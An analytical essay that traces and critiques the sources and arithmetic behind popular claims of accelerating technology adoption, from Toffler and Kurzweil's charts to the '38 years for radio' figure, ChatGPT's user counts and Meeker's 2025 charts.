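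Toffler was open about his loose standards of evidence. In the introduction, he asks readers to attend to the "general theme, rather than detail", and defends using anecdotes and informed opinion where hard data are lacking. He also writes that any facts that had gone out of date would help to verify the book's thesis about rapid change. His example is a professor who moves to another university while the book is in production, but that could also have happened to an author in 1870. If accurate and outdated facts both support the thesis, they don't test it. The *Manchester Guardian* reviewer was less cautious about the evidence than Toffler. The review, quoted in the paperback, praised the book for joining the insights of artists to "statistical analysis and operational research".

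Toffler's practical conclusions differ sharply from those of the inquiry that supplied the figures. Howard Bowen, who chaired the Commission, wrote in an introduction to its report that there should be "no thought of deliberately slowing down the rate of technological advancement". For Toffler, the "first and most pressing need" was "to halt the runaway acceleration". He therefore believed that society could halt it, through measures such as new ways of regulating technology. An argument that the same acceleration will lead to machine intelligence has to assume that nobody will stop it.

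Gioia's *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock* argues that the exact opposite of Toffler's prediction happened. If Gioia is right, that is evidence against the forecast of mass disorientation but not against the lag figures, since people might cope well with fast change or grow bored during it.

### Other readings of the same period

Daniel Bell, a member of the Commission, argued in *Welcome to the post-industrial society* (1976) that innovations came increasingly from "the codification of theoretical knowledge" and less from "random" inventions. His claim is compatible with the Commission's finding of no sharp break in the pace of progress, because innovations can come from a new source without coming any faster. It also complicates a measure like Lynn's, because a product that draws on theory built up by many people over decades may have no single basic discovery from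 which to start counting.

Other researchers looked at similar intervals and were struck by how long they were. Robinson (1980), in *Technological Learning, Technological Substitution, and Technological Change*, defined the innovation process as the full cycle from invention to full commercialization. Robinson thought that covering it required a time horizon of at least 20 years, and that many innovations needed half a century or more to reach commercial maturity. The disagreement with Toffler is partly one of tone, since Lynn's postwar average of 14 years and Young's of eight add up to 22, just above Robinson's minimum. But Robinson regarded half a century as common, and so did not find long delays unthinkable.

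Gerhard Mensch published a much larger collection of cases in 1975. *Time for a Change*, a later essay on how innovations spread, reports that he analyzed several hundred major innovations from the previous two centuries and found a typical span of about 15 to 40 years between invention and innovation. Lynn's earliest average, 37 years, is near the top of that range, and the latest, 14 years, is just below the bottom. The range neither confirms nor contradicts the fall that Lynn reported. Testing that would require sorting Mensch's cases by date and using the same definition of an invention for old and new cases.

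## Does Kurzweil's adoption chart rest on the same data?

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) made much the same argument as Toffler but used different data. His adoption chart shows how long various technologies took to reach a quarter of Americans, and in his notes he attributes none of its figures to Lynn or Young.

### Three charts and their sources

The chart is the last of three consecutive charts in the book's second chapter. The first shows the growth of the telephone, which Kurzweil says took about half a century to reach "significant levels of usage". The second shows the cell phone, which took only a decade. The third, "Mass Use of Inventions", compares several technologies, and he sees in it "a smooth acceleration" in the adoption of communication technologies over the past century.

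For the telephone, the book's endnotes cite a 2001 paper on pricing in the history of communications by Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T's research laboratory. In an abstract posted to the Politech mailing list, Odlyzko describes a recurring pattern of rising quality, falling prices and growing usage, from the mail to the internet. For the cell phone, the endnotes cite a 2004 survey by the industry's trade association.

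"Mass Use of Inventions" has three sources. A spreadsheet from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) covers electricity, the telephone, radio, television and mobile phones. Its file name matches the document number of the FCC's *Inquiry Concerning Deployment of Advanced Telecommunications Capability to All Americans*, opened in 2000. The other two sources are a Census Bureau report on home computers and internet use, and a page of *Newsweek* from April 1998.

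Lynn, Young, Toffler and the 1966 Commission do not appear in these notes. Lynn measured innovation lags, while Kurzweil measured adoption times, which are closer to Young's figures. Their two sets of data are independent, but they would make a stronger case for acceleration if they measured the same thing.

The half-century for the telephone does not come from that measure. The first chart, *Growth of U.S. Phone Industry, Revenues (Millions) and Calls per Day (Millions)*, does not plot users, and curves of that kind have no obvious point at which usage becomes significant. In a note to the third chart, Kurzweil says the telephone took 35 years to reach a quarter of the population, and the note's other figures imply 13 years for the mobile phone. The mobile phone therefore spread 2.7 times as fast as the telephone by the note's figures, but five times as fast by those in the main text. In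 a later talk, Kurzweil (2006) combined the main text's half-century with the note's threshold, saying that the telephone took half a century to reach a quarter of Americans.

### The Dallas Fed's table

Most of the chart's values had already appeared in the 1990s. In *The Economy at Light Speed*, an essay in the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas's annual report, Cox and Alm (1996) listed how long eleven products took to reach a quarter of the US population after their invention. The table below compares their figures with Kurzweil's. Some of Kurzweil's figures come from reprints of the chart or follow from the yearly rates in the note.

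| Technology | Base year, Cox and Alm | Years | Base year, Kurzweil | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1873 | 46 | 1873 | 46 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 35 | 1876 | 35 |
| Automobile | 1886 | 55 | – | – |
| Airplane | 1903 | 64 | – | – |
| Radio | 1906 | 22 | 1897 | 31 |
| Television | 1926 | 26 | 1926 | 26 |
| Videocassette recorder (VCR) | 1952 | 34 | – | – |
| Microwave oven | 1953 | 30 | – | – |
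| Personal computer | 1975 | 16 | 1975 | 16 |
| Mobile phone | 1983 | 13 | 1983 | 13 |
| Internet or web | 1991 | 7 | 1991 | 7 |

Six of the seven shared entries agree exactly. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, especially for the mobile phone, because Cox and Alm counted phones per registered passenger car. The country had far fewer passenger cars than people, so counting phones per person would probably have given a longer time. Kurzweil's notes to the chart do not cite the essay. The chart and the essay may share a source, or the figures may have reached Kurzweil through the *Newsweek* page.

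The exception is radio, and even there the two lists agree on the end point. Both 1906 plus 22 and 1897 plus 31 give 1928, so only the start has moved. Either start is defensible, since Marconi was sending telegraph signals by 1897 and experimenters were transmitting speech by 1906. But the choice matters for the claim of smoothness. If radio took 22 years, television was slower than radio, and the trend reverses between them. If radio took 31, every technology on Kurzweil's list spread faster than the one before. (Counted from the first department-store receivers of 1920, radio took eight years, about as long as the web.)

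The four products that appear only in the Dallas table would also have broken the trend. The automobile and the airplane took longer to spread than the telephone, and the VCR and the microwave oven took longer than television. Leaving them out makes sense in a chart of communication technologies, although the chart includes electricity, which is not one, and omits the VCR, which arguably is. But Kurzweil generalizes from the chart to all new paradigms, which makes the omissions harder to justify.

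Cox and Alm saw that the VCR and the microwave oven were awkward cases for them, so they changed the base year to 1971, when the microchip arrived. Fewer than 1 percent of households had either product that year, and by 1986 a quarter had both, which gives a span of 15 years. That may be a sensible way to explain their spread, but Cox and Alm don't use the same rule for television or the telephone in their table.

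Cox and Alm did not even measure the quarter the same way for every product. For most products, they used the share of households that owned one. For automobiles, they divided the number of vehicles by the number of people aged 16 and over, and for the airplane they took air miles per person as a percentage of the 1996 figure. The airplane's 64 years therefore end in 1967, when Americans flew a quarter as many miles per person as they would in 1996. A different comparison year would have given the airplane a different adoption time.

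The last entry was still a forecast when the annual report for 1996 came out in 1997, since seven years from 1991 is 1998. The forecast may well have come true, and the census report that Kurzweil cites is recent enough for him to have checked the forecast.

For the base years, a reissue of the essay by the think tank NCPA refers readers to an earlier Dallas Fed report and a 1991 wall chart of science and invention. Lists like these usually give each invention one date, which may mark any stage of its development. The reissue's notes and the original's references don't include Lynn or Toffler either. The bank president's covering letter does describe a "third-wave" economy, a phrase Toffler had popularized, so the bank had picked up his vocabulary even if it hadn't used his figures.

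### Reprints

The chart was published again in 2014, when the web turned 25. The Economist reported in *Happy birthday world wide web* (2014) that the web had reached a quarter of Americans in seven years, compared with 26 for television, 35 for the telephone and 46 for electricity. DeSilver (2014), in *Chart of the Week*, republished the graphic for the Pew Research Center and identified the website of Kurzweil's book as the source of the data. Both publications therefore showed the same set of numbers. DeSilver also reported Kurzweil's forecast that human and machine intelligence would merge around 2045, adding that not everyone would go that far.

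The figures changed slightly as they spread. The economics blog econlife (2014) put the web's adoption time at nine years because it counted from Tim Berners-Lee's 1989 memo proposing the web rather than from the first web pages in 1991.

The World Economic Forum made a similar argument with different data in *A brief history of technology* (2018). Its charts, taken from the research site Our World in Data via Visual Capitalist, show the share of US households with each technology over time. Tablet computers spread especially fast, from almost no households to 50 percent in about five years. The article suggests that newer products spread quickly partly because they need fewer new pipes, cables and wires. It treats faster adoption and faster technical progress as two separate trends, whereas Kurzweil uses the first to measure the second.

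### From adoption to progress

Kurzweil makes that link in a single clause, writing that the rate at which people adopt new paradigms "parallels the rate of technological progress" and is doubling every decade. A paradigm here is a general method, such as making computers more powerful by shrinking the transistors on a chip.

Kurzweil expects progress to speed up because of the law of accelerating returns, which he based on two feedback loops in the 2001 essay. In the first, each stage helps build the next, as when engineers use existing computers to design better ones. In the second, a technology that becomes more cost-effective attracts more investment, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises. He also applies the law to biology, since the first cells took billions of years to evolve and *Homo sapiens* only hundreds of thousands.

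Any single paradigm eventually reaches a limit, but the approaching limit encourages people to pay for research into a replacement. Kurzweil thinks the two resources needed by the process as a whole are "relatively unbounded". One is the growing store of methods from earlier stages. The other is the variety of the environment, which in technology comes from human ingenuity and changing markets.

The first loop is close to Toffler's self-feeding engine. It gives a reason to expect engineers to develop new technologies faster, but buyers may not adopt them faster, because adoption also depends on prices, incomes and what people already own. According to the chart, the personal computer reached a quarter of Americans in 1991, the year the web opened to the public, so the web could spread quickly among people who already had the machine it needed. Kurzweil could fairly reply that accelerating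 returns work this way, with one stage preparing the way for the next. But the web's quick spread shows that it was easy to adopt, not that breakthroughs were coming closer together.

The term "paradigm-shift rate" hides this gap. It is supposed to mean the overall pace of technical progress, but in the notes to the book Kurzweil measures it by how long people take to adopt new communication technologies. If the term only means adoption speed, the chart measures it, but a doubling means only that people are taking up new products twice as fast. If it means progress in general, the chart is indirect evidence, and somebody has to show that adoption speed and progress rise together.

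The 1966 Commission had used productivity growth to check whether shorter lags went with faster progress. In the official statistics available when Cox and Alm wrote, they did not. Output per person had grown by just over 1 percent a year for more than twenty years, a rate that pessimists cited as evidence of decline. Cox and Alm blamed the statistics. Other economists had estimated that the consumer price index overstated inflation by an average of 1.1 percentage points a year, and correcting for that would roughly double the growth rate. Cox and Alm may have been right that official figures miss much of the value of new products. But they were using adoption times as a reason to distrust the growth figures, so the growth figures could no longer serve as independent support for the adoption times.

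### Twenty thousand years in a century

From the ten-year doubling, Kurzweil concludes that the twenty-first century will bring 200 centuries of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. The figure also appears in the 2001 essay, and a simple sum reproduces it. Suppose the first decade runs at twice the rate of 2000, the second at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times in the tenth:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

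This treats each decade as if it ran from the start at the rate it reaches only at the end. If the rate rises continuously, the total is

∫₀¹⁰⁰ 2^(t/10) dt = (10 / ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years.

Kurzweil seems to have used the stepwise version, since it matches another number in the essay. He wrote that the world would see a century of progress in only 25 calendar years. In the stepwise version, the first decade contributes 20 years of progress, the second 40, and the first half of the third another 40, for a total of 100. With continuous growth, a century of progress would take about 30 years.

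The argument depends far more on the doubling time, which the calculation compounds for a hundred years, than on the difference between 20,460 and 14,800, either of which would be extraordinary.

### How fast does the chart itself fall?

If the rate of adoption doubles every decade, adoption time has to halve every decade. Across the whole chart, it fell from 46 years for electricity to 7 for the web, over the 118 years between their base years. The halving time is

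H = 118 × ln 2 / ln(46/7) ≈ 43 years.

Starting from the personal computer instead gives 16 × ln 2 / ln(16/7), or about 13 years. The table shows what each part of the chart would imply for the twenty-first century, assuming continuous growth and accepting that adoption speed measures progress:

| Basis | Halving time in years | Progress in a century, in years at the rate of 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity to web | 43.4 | 250 |
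| Personal computer to web | 13.4 | 3,400 |
| Kurzweil's round figure | 10 | 14,800 |
| Mobile phone to web | 9.0 | 29,000 |

At the chart's long-run pace, the century would bring two and a half centuries of progress instead of two hundred.

In the note, Kurzweil calculates that adoption time fell by an average of 1.6 percent a year between radio and the web, which implies a halving time of about 44 years. He instead uses the most recent step, from the mobile phone in 1983 to the web in 1991, when adoption time fell by 7.4 percent a year. At that rate it halves in about nine years, which he rounds to a decade in the main text. He adds that nine years is probably too cautious, because the decline had been speeding up throughout the century.

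Using the latest step is reasonable if the acceleration is itself accelerating, since an average over a century would then understate the current pace. The steps do mostly follow that pattern:

| Step | Adoption time in years | Gap between base years | Halving time in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity to telephone | 46 to 35 | 3 | 8 |
| Telephone to radio | 35 to 31 | 21 | 120 |
| Radio to television | 31 to 26 | 29 | 114 |
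| Television to personal computer | 26 to 16 | 49 | 70 |
| Personal computer to mobile phone | 16 to 13 | 8 | 27 |
| Mobile phone to web | 13 to 7 | 8 | 9 |

The halving time gets shorter at every step from the telephone onward, but the note begins with the telephone and leaves out the step before it, which had the shortest halving time of all. If adoption time had kept halving every eight years after 1876, television would have reached a quarter of Americans in about five months, but it took 26 years. The ten-year figure is also based on a single step between two technologies, which makes it a poor guide to the next century.

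The halving time is also sensitive to small changes in the dates. With econlife's figures for the web, which give an adoption time of nine years starting in 1989, the halving time since the mobile phone rises from 9 years to 11. With Cox and Alm's date for radio, adoption time increases from radio to television, so that step has no halving time.

The shape of the curve is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the 2006 talk, Kurzweil called the adoption chart, which bends downward on a logarithmic axis, "better than exponential growth". But a linear fall also bends downward on that axis, and the chart's first century fits one very closely. A linear fall from the telephone's 35 years in 1876 to the personal computer's 16 in 1975 gives 31.0 years for radio and 25.4 for television, and the plotted values are 31 and 26. An exponential through the same end points gives 29.6 and 23.6.

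Extended past 1975, the straight line gives 14.5 years for the mobile phone, close to the plotted 13, and 12.9 for the web, which took 7. Almost all the evidence for a faster-than-linear fall therefore comes from the web. The line's close fit to the earlier points depends on dating radio from 1897, as the smooth acceleration does, so it can't establish that the fall was linear. With five or six points, and base years that can move by a decade, the chart can't establish an exponential fall either.

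Elsewhere in the book, Kurzweil responds to the worry that only the rich would benefit from new technology. He writes that an information technology takes about a decade to go from an expensive product for early adopters to something cheap and ubiquitous. He expected that lag to shrink to five years by about 2015 and to two or three years by about 2025. Microsoft's count of 1.2 billion AI users in under three years is weak support for this forecast, because that is only about a seventh of the world's people, and ChatGPT was free from its first day, so it never went through the expensive stage from which Kurzweil's lag begins.

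## How did "38 years for radio, four for the Internet" come to be accepted as fact?

Kurzweil's chart measures adoption by share of the population, but the most widely quoted figures use a fixed number of people. According to these figures, radio took 38 years to reach 50 million users, television 13 and the Internet four. By 2000, a marketing manual was presenting them as a "Cyberfact". Gisle Hannemyr began collecting examples of the claim in January 2001, with help from a newsgroup and a mailing list, and soon had several hundred. In *The Internet as Hyperbole* (2003), Hannemyr traced the figures back to a single graph.

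Most of the writers who used the figures gave no source. Others credited a person, and Hannemyr counted more than a dozen different names, including Bill Gates, who may never have made the claim. Most writers also didn't say which country the figures described. One newsletter, citing a Goldman Sachs report, applied the same 38, 13 and four years to Asia.

### A bank's graph

The earliest version Hannemyr found is in a May 1997 report on Internet retailing that Mary Meeker and Sharon Pearson wrote for the investment bank Morgan Stanley. According to Tech Monitor, Meeker's annual report on Internet advertising had already suggested that users might embrace the Internet faster than they had embraced newspapers, radio or television.

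The graph starts radio in 1922 and shows about 50 million American users in 1960, which is where the 38 years come from. It starts television in 1950 and shows about 45 million users in 1960. The Internet starts around 1994 and takes five years to reach 50 million users, which must have been partly a forecast, since the report came out in 1997. Meeker and Pearson gave their source as "Morgan Stanley Technology Research".

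As a quick check, Hannemyr divided the graph's 1960 figures by the US population. By those figures, only 28 percent of Americans used radio that year and 25 percent used television, which contradicts every other statistic on the subject. Hannemyr's own estimates are 149 million radio users and 142 million television users. Hannemyr called the curves "balderdash" but could not explain the gap, and Meeker and Pearson did not reply to questions about their source.

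The graph probably counted homes rather than people. The average American household had about 3.3 members in 1960, and dividing Hannemyr's estimates by 3.3 gives 45 million homes with a radio and 43 million with a television, close to the graph's 50 and 45 million. Hannemyr describes the radio line as more or less straight, so it would pass through about 22 million in 1939. That is much closer to the census figure of 27.5 million American homes with a radio that year than to Hannemyr's estimate of 99 million people for 1940.

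The comparison may count households for radio but people for the Internet. If so, radio would have had to reach more than nine in ten of the roughly 54 million US households in 1960 to have 50 million "users", while the Internet had to reach only about a fifth of the population.

### A government sentence

In April 1998, *The Emerging Digital Economy*, written by Margherio, Henry and colleagues for the US Department of Commerce, put the graph into words. It said that the Internet's pace of adoption "eclipses all other technologies that preceded it", and gave 38 years for radio, 13 for television and four for the Internet.

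Their endnotes are more careful. The radio and television figures cover the United States, while the Internet figure is worldwide, and the team acknowledged that nobody had exact numbers for it. They started counting in 1993, when Mosaic, a web browser that people without technical training could use, was released. Although they started a year earlier than Morgan Stanley, their figure is a year shorter because they put worldwide use at 50 million in 1997.

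In the same passage, the personal computer is said to have taken 16 years to reach 50 million users, counted from the first kit for hobbyists. The Internet's equivalent of that kit might be the ARPANET, the research network that began operating in 1969. Counted from then, the Internet took 28 years to reach 50 million users.

The switch from American to worldwide users made little difference. In December 1997 the Los Angeles Times (1997) reported survey estimates of just over 50 million users in the United States alone. Four years is therefore a fair figure for the Internet if one accepts 1993 as the start, but the figures for radio and television are misleading.

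Newspapers repeated the sentence at once. A month later, Curt (1998) wrote in the newspaper column *Internet Info for Real People* that quotations from the report had "quickly ricocheted through mass media". The Minnesota Daily printed the three figures but left out the endnotes and the condition that the Internet's four years began when it opened to the general public.

### Three more versions

In October 1998 Charles Gerlach and David Kohn used the figures in a report for the European Commission that copied much of the Commerce Department's text without credit. In January 1999 a supplement to the British newspaper *The Observer* changed all three figures, to about 37 years for radio, 15 for television and just over three for the World Wide Web.

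Hannemyr guesses that, in the last change, someone at the newspaper subtracted a year because they knew the web had appeared a year after the Internet opened to commercial providers. But the Commerce Department had already started its count from a web browser, so there was no extra year to subtract. The guess also doesn't explain the new numbers for radio and television.

Finally, the academic book *Planet Internet* (2000) cited *The Observer* and added that the figures were "world-wide". That cannot be right for radio, which by Hannemyr's estimate had passed 50 million users in the United States alone by 1930. Carsten Sørensen, who co-wrote the chapter, later found Hannemyr a copy of the *Observer* supplement after a library had given up looking for it.

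| Version | Radio | Television | Internet or web | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, 1997 | 38 | 13 | Internet, 5 | United States |
| Margherio and colleagues, 1998 | 38 | 13 | Internet, 4 | US for radio and television, world for the Internet |
| European Commission report, 1998 | 38 | 13 | Internet, 4 | Not given |
| *The Observer*, 1999 | 37 | 15 | Web, just over 3 | Not given |
| *Planet Internet*, 2000 | 37 | 15 | Web, within 3 | World |

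Each writer after the first could cite a respectable source, and few people copied the endnotes containing the caveats. The figures were also useful for advocacy. In March 1999 Alpesh Patel cited them in a memorandum to the British House of Commons calling for urgent support for electronic commerce. The memorandum also repeated an estimate that Internet traffic was doubling every two days, which would mean growth by a factor of about 10⁵⁵ in a year. Hannemyr did not conclude that the figures had shaped policy, since politicians often choose a policy first and look for supporting facts afterwards.

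Stéphane Bortzmeyer, a French blogger who commented on *The Internet as Hyperbole* in 2010, proposed another reason. People in the media noticed the Internet when newspapers began to write about it, and press coverage grew much more suddenly than use did.

### Hannemyr's recount

Hannemyr then made new estimates for the United States, the only large region with enough data. The first problem was choosing base years. Hannemyr started each count when people had largely settled what the technology was for, so that a return to the earlier alternatives was unlikely. The sociologist Michel Callon calls this "irreversibility".

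The count for the telephone starts in 1878, when the first commercial switchboard connected 21 subscribers in New Haven, Connecticut. Before then, some people had thought of the telephone as a way to relay concerts, and others as a way to listen in on the office from home. Radio starts in 1920 with the first commercial broadcasting station, and television in 1945, when American firms could resume making sets after the war. The Internet starts in 1989, when commercial providers began selling access to a network that had mostly served academics.

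With households again multiplied by average household size, the estimates in millions of people are:

| Years after base year | Telephone (1878) | Radio (1920) | Television (1945) | Internet (1989) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 17 | 16 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 56 | 80 | 79 |
| 15 | 1.2 | 86 | 142 | – |
| 20 | 3.8 | 99 | 161 | – |
| 25 | 10 | 115 | 179 | – |
| 30 | 19 | 133 | – | – |
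| 35 | 32 | 137 | – | – |
| 40 | 42 | 149 | – | – |
| 45 | 59 | – | – | – |

Radio, television and the Internet each passed 50 million users in under ten years, while the telephone took about 43. Linear interpolation between the rows gives roughly nine years for radio and eight for both television and the Internet, but these estimates are too rough to rank the three.

The U.S. population also more than doubled between 1930 and 1999. After ten years, radio and television had each reached a little under half of Americans, while the Internet had reached less than a third, making it the slowest of the three by that measure.

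Adoption time fell sharply between the telephone and radio, then barely changed for the rest of the century. This does not look like the exponential decline that someone looking for acceleration would expect.

The method's main weakness is counting everyone in a household as a user. Hannemyr thought this would inflate the user counts for the telephone and the Internet more than those for radio and television, because the telephone and the Internet were harder to use and more people in a connected home would not have used them. If so, a more accurate count would make the Internet's adoption look even slower.

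There is also an error in the other direction, because a count of connected homes misses people who went online only at work or school. The Los Angeles Times reported that most users in 1997 went online in those places. The two errors seem to have roughly cancelled out, since Hannemyr's estimates cross 50 million in about 1997, the same year as the surveys.

The choice of 1989 is easier to dispute. Most people had no practical use for the Internet until the web arrived, and counting from 1993 gives four years, as the Commerce Department did. But by the department's own figures, the Internet already had nearly five million American users in 1993. Radio had far fewer than five million in 1922, 17 million in 1925 and 50 million in about 1929, so it took between four and seven years to grow from five million to 50 million. The Internet may have been somewhat quicker, but the difference is much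 smaller than the one between 38 years and four.

### After the correction

The figures kept spreading after Hannemyr's study, and at least once the study helped spread them. In July 2004, Donna Hoffman, Thomas Novak and Alladi Venkatesh cited it in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing magazine, as having "empirically demonstrated" that the Internet had spread far faster than earlier media. They quoted from a sentence near the start of Hannemyr's paper but left out the sentence's opening words, "It is widely believed that". On a web page that tracks references to the paper, Hannemyr asked whether they had read beyond the abstract.

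The figures resurfaced in a report on innovation and jobs by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University. An accompanying chart gave radio its usual 38 years and television 13, but now listed 75 years for the telephone and 35 days for the mobile game Angry Birds. In *50 Million Users* (2015), an article for the *Wall Street Journal*'s Real Time Economics, Timothy Aeppel pointed out that the numbers were not as thoroughly researched as they looked.

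The 35-day figure is for a sequel, *Angry Birds Space*. MacRumors' *'Angry Birds Space' Reaches 50 Million Downloads in Under Six Weeks* (2012) reported an announcement by Rovio, the game's maker, that the game had reached 50 million downloads in that time. The original game took about a year, according to Alibaba Cloud's *"Angry Birds" behind the red*, a translated account. A sequel starts with an audience that already knows the game. Download counts are also a weaker measure than user counts, because one person can download a game to several devices or never play it.

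The figure for the telephone varies the most. It is 34 years in the quotation credited to Gates, about 43 in Hannemyr's estimate, 50 in the Visual Capitalist table and 75 in the Oxford chart. People who repeat these numbers rarely give a base year or a country, so readers cannot tell whether the differences come from different definitions or from mistakes.

### Where ChatGPT's two months came from

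The claim that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months has a clearer origin, a research note by the bank UBS that Hu (2023) reported for Reuters in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. UBS estimated that ChatGPT, launched on November 30, 2022, had 100 million monthly active users in January 2023, meaning people who used it at least once that month.

UBS, working from outside OpenAI, used data from the web-traffic firm Similarweb, which estimated that about 13 million unique visitors a day had used ChatGPT in January. Similarweb's *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits* described the UBS estimate as based "in part" on the firm's data.

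The number of daily visitors doesn't determine the number of monthly users. Thirteen million visitors a day for 31 days adds up to 403 million daily visitors, so ChatGPT could have had anywhere from 13 million users that month, if the same people came back every day, to 403 million, if nobody came back. An estimate of 100 million implies that the average user visited on about four days.

Journalists also reported the note differently. *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) gave 123 million monthly visitors in under three months. Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly reached 100 million users in January* gave 57 million for the first month and described the service as "on pace" to pass 100 million in January.

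UBS concluded that its analysts could recall no faster growth by a consumer internet app in 20 years, and the estimate doesn't have to be exact to support that. The closest comparison, TikTok's nine months, comes from another data firm, Sensor Tower, according to the fuller Reuters text in the Lincoln Daily News. Even if the true figure was only half the estimate, ChatGPT gained 50 million users in two months. Its later growth, to 800 million weekly users by April 2025, also makes a very fast start easy to believe.

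This figure becomes misleading when writers compare it with figures for much older technologies. UBS compared ChatGPT with other apps, but Euronews (2025) called it the fastest "technology" to reach 100 million users. MediaVillage's *1998 E-Commerce Report* lists 38 years for radio, 13 for television, 10 for cable television and five for the web, then adds ChatGPT's two months as though it belonged to the same series.

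### A web service beside a telephone network

An early telephone customer had to pay for equipment and wires. In 1877 the Bell company charged $20 a year to lease two telephones for social use and $40 for business use, and under the first leases a subscriber could call only one other party. Extending the network was expensive. In 1885 the company that ran a 200-mile section of the line between Boston and New York announced that it would close the section, which worked well but did not earn enough.

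ChatGPT's first users had already paid for their phones, computers and internet connections, and the service was free. It also needed no factory or inventory. The World Economic Forum's *How long does it take to hit 50 million users* (2018) calls this contrast between physical and digital products "Atoms Versus Bytes".

Like the products, the thresholds differ, both in the share of people they represent and in who counts as a user. When the telephone reached 50 million Americans in about 1921, they were nearly half of the population, and most of them lived in homes that paid for a line. ChatGPT's 100 million users were under 2 percent of the 5.5 billion people now online, and they included anyone who visited even once in January.

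ChatGPT's first two months are more comparable to the rise of a hit radio program in 1940, when most homes already had a set. The time that program took to find an audience wouldn't show how fast radio technology was advancing. The telephone network is more comparable to the technology ChatGPT needed before it could spread, including the internet, smartphones and data centers, which took decades to build.

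The base year also matters for ChatGPT. The Commerce Department counted how long radio had been "in existence". OpenAI released GPT-1, the first of the language models that led to ChatGPT, in June 2018. Counted from then, ChatGPT took over four and a half years to reach 100 million users, about as long as Facebook.

### Meeker's 2025 charts

Meeker returned to the subject 28 years after the Morgan Stanley graph, as a partner at the investment firm BOND. *Trends* (Meeker, Simons and colleagues, 2025), a slide report on artificial intelligence, includes several charts of adoption speed. One compares how long internet services took to reach 100 million users: 10.3 years for Netflix, 4.5 for Facebook and 0.2 for ChatGPT. Comparing internet services with one another is fairer than comparing them with radio, although Netflix charged its customers from the start.

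Another chart goes back to 1908 but includes prices, converted to 2024 dollars:

| Product | Year | Days to one million customers or users | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Model T | 1908 | About 2,500 | $29,330 |
| TiVo video recorder | 1999 | About 1,680 | $945 |
| iPhone | 2007 | 74 | $756 |
| ChatGPT | 2022 | 5 | $0 |

Each product was newer, cheaper and faster to reach a million people than the one before. Because date and price changed together across only four products, it is impossible to tell from the chart how much each contributed to the faster adoption. Price doesn't explain all of the difference, since the iPhone cost only a fifth less than the TiVo but sold more than twenty times as fast.

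BOND also compared how quickly the Internet and ChatGPT spread abroad. It took 23 years for 90 percent of Internet users to be outside North America, and ChatGPT's mobile app reached that share in its third year. The chart starts the Internet in 1990, though another slide dates its public release to 1993. It starts ChatGPT in May 2023, when the app came out, though the service had been open to the public since November 2022. Neither choice changes the overall result, but the Internet could spread only as countries built connections, which were already in place when the app launched. Meeker and her colleagues acknowledged this, writing that existing internet infrastructure "allows for wicked-fast adoption".

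The chart closest to the claim of exponential acceleration shows how long technologies took to reach half of American households. It gives 42 years for the Second Industrial Revolution, 20 for the personal computer, 12 for the desktop internet, six for the mobile internet and "3 Years?" for AI. The first four figures come from a 2023 Morgan Stanley analysis. According to a note, the AI figure is based on the assumption that the time will halve again.

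The slide's heading nevertheless describes AI as "following pattern". The three-year figure is a prediction from that pattern, so it cannot be evidence that AI is following it; only a survey of households could provide that. NDTV Profit's *Mary Meeker AI Trends Report* presented the figure as a finding, writing that AI "took only three years to reach 50% user adoption" in the United States. It dropped the question mark and changed households to users.

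## Do Kurzweil's milestone charts show breakthroughs coming faster?

Kurzweil's best-known charts plot the time between one breakthrough and the next over four billion years. Milestone charts measure something closer to what people mean by technical progress than adoption charts do.

### How to read the countdown

The first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* has a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". The horizontal axis shows how many years ago an event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Kurzweil plots 22 points, starting with the origin of life and including cells with nuclei, reptiles, mammals, primates, upright walking, speech, agriculture, writing, printing, the Industrial Revolution, the telephone and the computer. The last point is the personal computer, which came 14 years before the World Wide Web.

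Both axes are logarithmic because the time spans involved differ so much. On a linear axis ten centimetres long that started with the origin of life, the 10,000 years since farming began would take up 0.00025 millimetres.

Kurzweil also plots a list by the physicist Theodore Modis in the same format. A few of its entries show how the numbers behave:

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone |
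|---|---|---|
| First multicellular life | 1,000,000,000 | 570,000,000 |
| First stone tools | 2,200,000 | 1,645,000 |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 |
| Renaissance | 539 | 314 |
| Industrial Revolution | 225 | 125 |
| Modern physics | 100 | 50 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 |

In each row, the gap is between half and nine-tenths of the milestone's age. When gaps are roughly proportional to ages, the points on a log-log chart fall along a straight line that drops toward the present. Kurzweil reads this line as "continual acceleration" because each gap is shorter than the one before.

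He also writes that order and complexity are growing exponentially in these charts, but a straight line here implies that the rate of breakthroughs grows hyperbolically. If the gaps between breakthroughs shrank exponentially, they would halve at regular intervals. On this line, the gap halves whenever the age halves, which took a billion years between two billion and one billion years ago, but only a century between 200 and 100 years ago. The implied rate becomes infinite at age zero, which is simply the date from which the author counts.

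The latest gaps also fit poorly with Kurzweil's ten-year doubling. If the interval had halved every decade from 1900, a 50-year gap would have shrunk to about a year and a half by 1950, but in Modis's list it shrank only to 45 years.

### A straight line without any acceleration

Suppose that exactly one important event has happened every ten years since 8100 BC, so that the true pace has never changed. An author who wants to cover all of history in four events, while including something recent, might choose one from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. Someone who followed the same rule in 1900 would get the same gaps:

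| Age of event in years | List made in 2000 | List made in 1900 | Years to the next event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8000 BC | 8100 BC | 9,000 |
| 1,000 | AD 1000 | AD 900 | 900 |
| 100 | 1900 | 1800 | 90 |
| 10 | 1990 | 1890 | – |

The gaps shrink tenfold each time, and both lists give a perfectly straight line. One seems to converge on 2000 and the other on 1900, although nothing unusual happened to the pace of events in either year.

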